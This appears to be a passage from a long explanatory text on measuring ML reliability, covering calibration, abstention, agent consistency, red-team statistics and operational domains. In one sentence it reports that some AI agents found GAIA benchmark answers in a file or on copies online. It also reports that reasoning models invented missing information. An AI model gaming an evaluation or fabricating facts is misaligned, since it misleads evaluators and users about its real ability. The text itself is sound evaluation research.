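Under a shift, the places are no longer equally likely, so the guarantee fails. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 97.8% of healthy films but only 70% of pneumonia films. Average coverage is the guaranteed 95% when 10% of films show pneumonia, but falls to 87% when 40% do. Computing a separate q for each label would prevent this loss, because the guarantee then holds within each class. Correcting for other shifts requires knowing how much more common each kind of film has become, which the hospital cannot know for kinds it has never seen.

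Even without a shift, the sets could be wrong for every rare anomaly and still meet the 95% target, because the guarantee is an average over all films. They are always wrong for a film that shows a disease without a label.

### When the model should answer

In selective prediction, the model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its error rate on those. The earlier model that referred its least confident 10% of films had a coverage of 90%. It answered wrongly on 0.8% of all films, so its risk was 0.8/90, or 0.89%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve is the average risk, so a smaller area is better.

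The area depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks correct answers above errors. Suppose a model gets four films out of five right, and we add the films one at a time from most to least confident. If the one error comes last, the risks after each film are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, an average of 0.04. If it comes first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, an average of 0.46.

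A detector of out-of-distribution inputs may still be poor at recognising inputs the model cannot handle. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which flags every out-of-distribution input and no others, in 54 combinations of network and test data. Even when the out-of-distribution inputs were new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because networks also misclassify ordinary images. It missed more with damaged images and adversarial attacks. It also rejected correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a network was still right on 80% of images, so flagging them all would reject four correct answers for each wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses the distinction between detecting unusual inputs and detecting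 model errors in aircraft landing systems, and favours judging monitors by whether they anticipate the model's errors.

The argument for anomaly detectors is that some errors do more harm than others. In every 10,000 films, model B, from the earlier comparison of two models, makes about 80 errors on normal films and 9 on anomalies. A perfect anomaly detector would catch only 10% of those errors. But if an error on an anomaly does 100 times as much harm as an error on a normal film, the detector would prevent 92% of the harm. A measure that counts all errors equally undervalues such a detector, for the same reason that average accuracy undervalued model A.

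*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from several research fields by the area under the risk–coverage curve. No method beat the simple baseline, the model's highest class probability, across a realistic range of failures. The table gives the average risk of this baseline and of the Mahalanobis detector, both with a vision transformer.

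| Test | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, shifted test data | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 photographs | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs mixed with other classes | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers mixed with photographs | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The detector outperformed the simpler method only when the test included new classes. It might therefore suit a hospital where the main concern is diseases the model has no label for, but the simpler method would be better if the concern is poor images.

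Small details of measurement can affect the result as much as the choice of method. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, so that different probabilities become tied. On CIFAR-10, storing the probabilities with more digits raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 for separating right answers from wrong ones, without changing its accuracy.

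The threshold depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with a referral, which none of these measures captures. If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its probability p of being right exceeds 95%, because only then is 20 × (1 − p) less than 1. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. A good ranking is enough only if the hospital has decided in advance what share of films to refer.

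### Abstention by language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it cannot answer, and for some questions that is the best response. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

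Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Additional training in reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, although it made models better at answerable questions. Reasoning models often invented missing information, sometimes after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. The models tested date from the time of GPT-4o and o1, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

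According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain from answering. If so, training models to act on this recognition may be easier than training the recognition itself.

Testers also need questions for which abstaining is certainly right. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses concepts that do not exist, and reports that a model's behaviour on them reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real concepts. Questions that have an answer the model cannot find are a harder case. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model that sensibly declines a question beyond its ability appears to abstain too much.

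A model that abstains often may still not abstain at the right times. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt states a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores t, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds t. Moon gave 1,000 short questions to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains.

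On a subset of the questions, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention, by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were therefore responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes. They barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so the failure cannot be due only to poor self-knowledge. Larger models seem to respond better to the threshold. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' own case study, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

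Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, to a confidence estimate recalibrated on questions with known answers. Coverage then cannot rise as the threshold rises. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the added line at a threshold of 0.5 when the recalibration used the same kind of questions as the test. It did worse than the added line at a threshold of 0.75 when Moon recalibrated on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another.

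## Whether reliability is separate from capability

Measuring robustness, calibration and abstention separately takes a lot of work. The hospital could skip most of that work if all three improved whenever accuracy did. Whether they do depends on how separate reliability is from capability, meaning how well a model does its task on average. One claim is that the two are different concepts. A further claim is that, in practice, a model can become much more capable without becoming much more reliable.

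Reliability is conceptually separate from capability, because two systems can succeed equally often but differ in how consistent they are. Suppose two AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, both succeed on 60% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of success on every task. If both try every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60 tasks, and the second on about 8 (0.6⁵ is 7.8%). A company that knows which 60 tasks the first agent can do could safely give it those, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also hold that average accuracy measures only capability, and that a claim of reliability needs a definition of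 failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

Even if reliability and accuracy are different properties, test accuracy could still indicate reliability. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not the temperature of the room, but people can read the temperature from it because the two rise together. If reliability rose with accuracy in the same way, the hospital would need to measure only accuracy.

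### Five scores for 500 vision models

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) looked for a relationship between capability and reliability in more than 500 image models. Each model had one of three tasks: identifying animals in pictures from wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite photographs, or finding cancer in tissue slides. Each received separate scores between 0 and 1 for held-out accuracy, robustness to distribution shifts, robustness to adversarial attacks, calibration, and detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

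The scores were largely independent. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that, on all three tasks, better-calibrated models also tended to be more robust to distribution shifts. Corso and colleagues conclude that choosing a model for one property does not determine its other properties, which is similar to what D'Amour and colleagues had found for copies of a single network.

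However, the analysis makes the scores look more independent than they are. Both robustness scores are ratios to held-out accuracy, which removes much of the effect of accuracy. Before computing the correlations, the researchers also grouped the models by training approach and subtracted each group's average. This removes any improvement that an approach brings to several scores at once, and some approaches did improve several. Models trained first on a large general image collection and then on pictures for the task were better at handling shifts, at calibration and at detecting foreign inputs. Combining several models improved every score except detection. Training on adversarial examples was the only approach that consistently improved robustness to attacks, but it lowered accuracy on the wildlife pictures.

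Among models trained in similar ways, accuracy was a poor guide to the other properties, but a better starting model improved several of them together. CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that funded the work, suggested that more varied pre-training might make reliable systems easier to build, but warned that improving the measured properties might not improve unmeasured ones.

### Twelve metrics for AI agents

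Language models have had far more pre-training than the models in that study. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

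They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Faults, changed environment, paraphrased instructions | Accuracy under each change, as a share of ordinary accuracy |
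| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Another language model checks the record of the task |

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The steady agent from the earlier example would score 1 overall, even though it fails on 40% of tasks.

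For the fault test, the researchers made some tool calls time out or return errors. To change the environment, they renamed data fields and reformatted dates and times. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The predictability score used here is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better.

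### What improved with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order.

The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, are good evidence that accuracy can miss important differences in reliability. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8% had the best and worst scores of all 15 for paraphrased instructions, at 0.96 and 0.76. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had an AUROC of 0.54, so its stated confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. It would have got a slightly better Brier score (0.84 instead of 0.81) by stating 80%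 confidence every time.

Other properties did improve with accuracy or were already good. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. The calibration score was 0.36 for the least accurate agent and between 0.80 and 0.93 for the six most accurate, although nearly all agents were overconfident on τ-bench. The least accurate agent broke no rules on 67% of tasks, compared with 94% to 99% for the six most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

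Across all 15 agents, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, so ranking the agents by either gives nearly the same order. But most of this correlation comes from the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93. The correlation is 0.54 for consistency and only 0.31 for robustness, and with 15 agents the 0.31 could easily be chance.

The finding that reliability has improved only slightly also depends on the scale. Reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on the dashboard and accuracy from 17% to 80%, so accuracy seems to have much more room to improve. Measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, the two improvements differ only modestly. The top-ranked agent's reliability shortfall is 58% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's (0.13 against 0.31), and its error rate is 70% smaller (25% against 83%). Robustness also had little room to rise, because even the weakest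 agent scored 0.92.

In their post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the trend in reliability continued in a straight line. They expect progress to slow down, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Why safety is left out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for limited harm when an agent breaks a rule. Their safety score is

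1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. They report it separately because rare disasters nearly vanish in an average. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and destroys a customer's records in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average to about 0.85.

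Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100 also scores 0.99, and few companies would consider it as dangerous as the one that destroys records. Someone choosing between them would need to know how often each agent commits violations of each severity.

### If agents were accurate enough

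Unless accuracy is perfect, two equally accurate agents can fail in quite different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make measuring reliability redundant, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states complete confidence. But they call this case practically irrelevant. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

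The objection is stronger than this reply implies, because consistency is nearly guaranteed well before accuracy is perfect. With an average accuracy of a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², since the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Harder benchmarks don't help the reply much either, because an airline whose agent books flights correctly 99.99% of the time has little reason to care that the agent fails on new mathematics problems.

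Calibration follows less automatically from capability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five agents from the GPT-5 series on CORE-Bench. The agents succeeded on 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. A user who checked every task with a stated confidence below 50% would have checked a lot of correct work. Users can easily correct this kind of error if they have past results to compare with the stated confidence. In the same test, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as expected if the objection is right.

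The objection fails for robustness. An agent could get every benchmark task right and still fail whenever someone rephrased the instruction, because the benchmark contains only the original wording. Defining "capability" to include success under every relevant change would exclude this agent, but it would also make robustness part of capability, and ordinary benchmark accuracy would no longer measure capability. If a model had near-perfect held-out accuracy, the hospital would need to do little further testing for consistency on ordinary films, but just as much testing on anomalies as before.

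Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the remaining errors are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest in their post that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, or between 10 and 0.1 failures per 10,000 tasks, before reliability stopped being a separate concern. Ten failures might be acceptable for an agent that handles refunds, but could be far too many for one that can delete a hospital's records.

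### How much the study can show

The study covers few tasks. On τ-bench, one task is nearly 4% of the total, and running it five times doesn't add more tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs of a task from variation between tasks. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency well. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but will average 0.2, because some tasks will by chance give the same result in four or five runs.

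Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that lets a language model use tools and decide what to do next. Another scaffold might have handled errors better or checked answers more carefully. The researchers also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

The metrics were also meant to be independent of accuracy. Each robustness score divides by ordinary accuracy, so it has the same faults as other such ratios, and outcome consistency rates an agent that always fails a task as highly as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent four times as accurate had 0.69. Metrics like these build in some separation between reliability and accuracy. This is sensible for studying how an agent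 fails, but it weakens the evidence that reliability has improved more slowly than capability.

The tests of robustness were mild. The researchers set software to interfere with 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the software retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then return an error for the agent to handle, and a task with ten calls would have about a one-in-five chance of including any such error. Near-perfect scores on this test are weak evidence that agents can cope with a long outage, and none of the tests resembles the arrival of a disease that a model has no label for.

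The Princeton team also had to correct two problems in its own measurements. The first version of the outcome consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent's five runs did not all have the same outcome, so an agent with four successes scored the same as one with three. Some agents had found GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team reports that the general trend remained after it fixed both problems.

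### Newer models

By late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. Other researchers have tested newer models, and their results are mixed on whether reliability lags behind capability.

Reliability is most clearly separate from capability in programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents difficult tasks in unfamiliar software projects, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate, earning full credit on 26.6% of its runs compared with 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It succeeded at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 47 and in all five runs on 9. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore better for someone who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

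Average scores can hide variation between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and results changed on 18% of them for one model and 46% for another. Improvements and failures nearly cancelled out, so each model's average score hardly moved.

On the other side, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared successive generations of models on tasks they could solve at least some of the time. Newer models solved these tasks more often in repeated runs on every benchmark except one about health. This is good evidence that consistent success has improved along with capability.

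The evidence on robustness is less encouraging. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed ten newer models mid-task. The three most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much performance, on average, as the others did. But across all ten, the relation between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. More worryingly, a model's robustness on one benchmark barely predicted its robustness on the other.

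*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used much harsher conditions than Rabanser and colleagues did. It compared clean tasks with the same tasks with realistic hazards added. The five models that did best on clean tasks fell from a 92.9% success rate to 46.3% when hazards were present. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third place to eighth place.

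That study counts a loss as one of reliability if the model still solves the task on some of four attempts, and as one of capability if it solves it on none. Every model that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues would count both kinds of loss as a lack of robustness, and therefore as unreliability. Because the two studies define reliability differently, their conclusions might seem to conflict, but they don't disagree about what happened to the agents. Under either definition, success on the clean tasks was a poor predictor of success on the others.

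### What a single reliability score can hide

Corso and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues each combine their metrics into one number, with equal weights by default, and both groups warn that this loses detail. In the score for agents, handling paraphrased instructions and using resources consistently each have a weight of one-ninth. An agent that gets worse at understanding rephrased requests can therefore keep the same score by making its resource use more predictable, even though this doesn't help a user whose request it misunderstood.

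On the dashboard, two agents have the same overall score of 0.80. One is the best of all 15 agents with paraphrased instructions (0.96) and the worst for outcome consistency (0.55). The other scores 0.80 with paraphrased instructions and 0.69 for outcome consistency. A company whose customers phrase things in many different ways might want the first agent, and one that has to treat identical cases alike might want the second. Another agent has an overall score of 0.76 although it fails on 72% of tasks, because the overall score leaves out accuracy. Corso and colleagues' score includes accuracy, but a model could still score 0.72 with 0.9 on four properties and zero on robustness to attacks.

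A score from one setting also may not hold in another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so the average of about 0.72 does not represent its consistency on either.

CSET concludes that reliability requirements should depend on the use, and that a single technical specification or test would be a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised. These minimums would work like the hospital's separate limits for each group of films.

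Minimum scores can change which agent a company chooses. Suppose an airline requires an outcome consistency of at least 0.80, a score of at least 0.90 with paraphrased instructions, and no violations on at least 95% of tasks. The top-ranked agent on the dashboard fails because it scores 0.84 with paraphrases. The second fails because it breaks a rule on 6% of tasks. Only the third-ranked agent passes, but its stated confidence is almost useless for deciding which cases to hand to a person. If the airline also required an AUROC of at least 0.70, none of the 15 agents would pass.

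## What can be claimed about anomalies nobody has tested

Minimum scores apply only to what somebody has tested. A hospital that uses a model also relies on it for films unlike any in the test, so the hospital needs a reason to think the results apply to those films too.

### Three conditions for a wider claim

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. Kaur writes about red-team tests, in which people try to get harmful outputs from a language model, but the conditions apply to other tests too:

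- Statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to reveal the differences that matter for safety.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- Structural generalization: success extends beyond the particular items in the test, so a model can't pass just by having learned those items.

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 300 films of patients with pacemakers, and the model gets them all right. By the rule of three, its error rate on such films is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the second condition fails if all 300 patients were adults and the hospital also treats children. The third fails if the test films show only one brand of pacemaker and the model works only on that brand.

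If the 300 films were a random sample of next year's pacemaker films, the third condition would add little, because a trick that worked on the sample would also work on most of the other films. The condition matters when the hospital wants to make claims about films that the sample does not represent, including films with any anomaly nobody has tested.

Kaur calculates how far a test result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the rate of harmful outputs is p and that it is half of p. If a model produces no harmful output on n independent prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of

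[(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 prompts. Its results can help distinguish between two possible rates of harmful output, p and half of p. If p is 1%, a test with no harmful outputs divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. If p is 0.1%, a test with no harmful outputs divides the odds by only 1.3. If p is one in 100,000, such a result barely changes the odds, whereas one harmful output nearly doubles them.

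The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, and that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100 before it is deployed. This takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1%, and about 92,000 if p is one in 10,000.

Testing more prompts does not help with the second condition. Kaur concludes that without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, since attacks should look different from ordinary questions, and Kaur had no large collection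 of real attacks to compare them with.

For rare failures, a skilled search can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of testers gets a harmful output in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of its campaigns against acceptable models. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if p were 0.1%. Measuring the team's actual success rate against unsafe models requires a model that is known to be unsafe. The hospital could train a copy of its model to rely on the letter E and see how often testers notice. That would show how well they find printed letters, but they might be much worse at finding cues that people can't see.

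### Whether a test set can represent the world

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in many safety-critical uses of computer vision, nobody can build a representative test set. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The accuracy that matters is the average over every image the model could receive. A camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images, so testers have to rely on a sample.
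2. A sample supports reliable conclusions about the rest if it is random, or if testers know enough about how people selected it.
3. Developers usually choose some classes and then fill each one with images they find online or photograph themselves. The result is not random, and nobody knows each image's chance of selection.
4. The sample itself doesn't reveal how large the resulting error is, and collecting more images in the same way need not reduce it.
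5. So accuracy on such a test set cannot establish that a model's failure rate is below a required limit.

For the fourth step, they use a formula from survey statistics:

expected squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of possible images and n is the number in the test. The variance σ² is at most 1/4, and ρ is the correlation between an image being in the test and the model being right about it. If ρ is unknown, the formula shows only that the squared error is below about 1/4. The accuracy could then typically be off by as much as 50 percentage points, however many images the test contains.

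Goldman and Tsotsos next suppose that ρ is 0.1, which social scientists would call small, and that the test contains half of all possible images. The typical error is then about 5 points, the same as for a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, developers would need to test 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to get within 5 points.

This conclusion is misleading. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves give a limit for small samples: ρ² can't exceed n/(N − n). A correlation of 0.1 is therefore possible only if the test contains at least about 1% of all images. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ can't exceed one in ten million. The real problem is how the test images are picked, not how many images are possible. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images, and its developers are twice as likely to pick an image it gets right as one it gets wrong. They will measure about 94.7%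 accuracy, whether there are a billion possible images or 10⁴⁰⁰. The true error rate is nearly twice the measured one, and picking more images in the same way won't change that.

The rest of the argument still holds, because developers rarely know how strongly their selection favours easy images. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten. For images, the best evidence is the drop in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test set.

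The third premise has exceptions. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, if these change little from year to year. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, similarly suggest that a carmaker could first sell the sensors as part of a driver assistance feature, record what the cars encounter over a year, and sample from the recordings. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to images collected from the web than to complete records of use.

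Even complete records leave out what has not happened yet, and reweighting can't make up for a missing kind of image. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend assessing how a model reaches its decisions rather than how accurate it is. This might expose the letter model, but inspectors can examine its decisions only on the films they have, so they would also have to assume it works the same way on others.

### How often something new will turn up

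Records of use can't show what an unseen kind of anomaly looks like, but they can show how often to expect one. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n scenes contain N₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

P(the next scene shows a kind never seen before) ≈ N₁ ÷ n

Suppose a car company logs 100,000 scenes and sorts the anomalies into kinds, such as a horse on the road or a traffic light on the back of a truck. If 50 kinds appear exactly once, about one future scene in 2,000 (50/100,000) will show a kind that is not in the log.

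This works because a scene removed from the log at random can be treated as the next one to arrive. It is new compared with the remaining scenes only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 50 of the 100,000 scenes.

The standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the 95% range runs from about one scene in 3,200 to one in 1,460.

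The National Academies ask whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. Ecologists use the same counts to estimate how many species they have missed. Their lower estimate is N₁² ÷ 2N₂, which here gives about 63 missing kinds. The counts give no upper estimate, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist without affecting the log.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on several assumptions:

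- The logged scenes and future scenes are independent draws from the same distribution. A log from summer does not show how often new kinds will appear in winter.
- Each encounter counts once. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will record the same horse many times, so that kind no longer appears exactly once. If this happened to 40 of the 50 kinds, the estimate would wrongly fall to one scene in 10,000.
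- Reviewers notice the anomalies. A kind that they overlook never enters the count.
- The sorting suits the purpose. If reviewers file deer and horses separately instead of as "large animal", more kinds will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise.

The estimate also does not measure how the car will behave. A model that has never seen a horse may still brake for one. In the worst case, it mishandles every new kind of anomaly, which causes a failure in about one scene in 2,000. That is a valid upper limit under these assumptions, but it is far too high for a car.

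### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

Developers usually have some evidence besides the final test, such as simulations, design reviews or an earlier version's record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can include this evidence, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend all of those probabilities. Littlewood and other reliability researchers therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one or two numbers and uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with them.

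Suppose the hospital will accept a failure rate of at most p = 1 in 1,000. Before the test, its engineers are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε = 1 in 10,000. Call this prior confidence θ. The least favourable case is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p, where a failing model is hardest to catch. After n films without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

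θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 830 films, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three. The saving depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Films without a failure needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The dispute over such priors is mainly about these differences. The case for the method is that ignoring good engineering evidence wastes testing time, and that a single stated number is easier to challenge than a whole distribution. The case against it is that it is conservative only about beliefs the engineers leave unstated. If 90% is too optimistic, the test will be too short, and engineers who start at 95% don't have to test anything.

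The prior is especially hard to justify for a learned model. If the engineers' 90% comes from held-out accuracy and the new films come from the same source, the engineers may be counting much the same evidence twice. An earlier version's record is better evidence, but D'Amour and colleagues retrained models and found that two versions with equal test scores can fail differently. An independent check, such as a comparison with laboratory results, is a stronger basis for the prior.

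For a kind of anomaly that nobody has tested, n is zero and the formula returns θ, so any claim about that kind depends entirely on the prior. Prior evidence can still reduce the testing needed for films like the tested ones.

### Restricting the operational domain

Engineers can avoid making some of these claims by limiting the conditions in which the system operates. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' study, says that safety engineers restrict the domain to achieve the performance they need, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Britain's MAA (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in military aircraft rely on models that stay fixed after training and operate only within a defined domain.

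Restricting a system to certain conditions helps only if the system can detect when those conditions no longer hold. The National Academies consider a driving system that works only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but the system needs cameras to recognise fog. If it uses a learned model to interpret the pictures, it will sometimes be wrong. Cheng and colleagues write that a detector trained on images probably couldn't distinguish pictures taken in Munich from those taken in another German city.

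New things also turn up inside the domain. A motorway on a clear day can still have a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the company collected its data. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
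| Known | A dry road with a clear view | Low sun that dazzles the camera |
| Unknown | A new model of van that the car treats like any other | A costume that keeps the car from recognising a pedestrian |

The examples in the bottom row are only illustrations, because a scenario that somebody can list is no longer unknown. Developers handle known hazards by changing the design or restricting the domain. They look for unknown ones through test drives and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Good–Turing estimate can support part of that argument, but it gives one figure for the whole bottom row rather than separate figures for the van and the costume.

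### Monitors and fallbacks

For anomalies that remain in the domain, engineers pair the model with a monitor and a fallback, such as the radiologist who reads the hospital's flagged films.

A car on a motorway can't switch off its perception when the images look strange, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out, because it still has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles until it stops. Braking fairly gently from 110 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about ten seconds and 156 metres. Stopping in the lane is also dangerous, because the cars behind may not stop in time.

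The fallback therefore has to be a way of driving. The National Academies suggest that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can, and at night turn up its headlights. If the object is new and might move, the car should keep well away from it. Pulling over safely requires some perception that still works, perhaps from radar or a simpler program. This backup is of little use if it fails on the same inputs as the main model.

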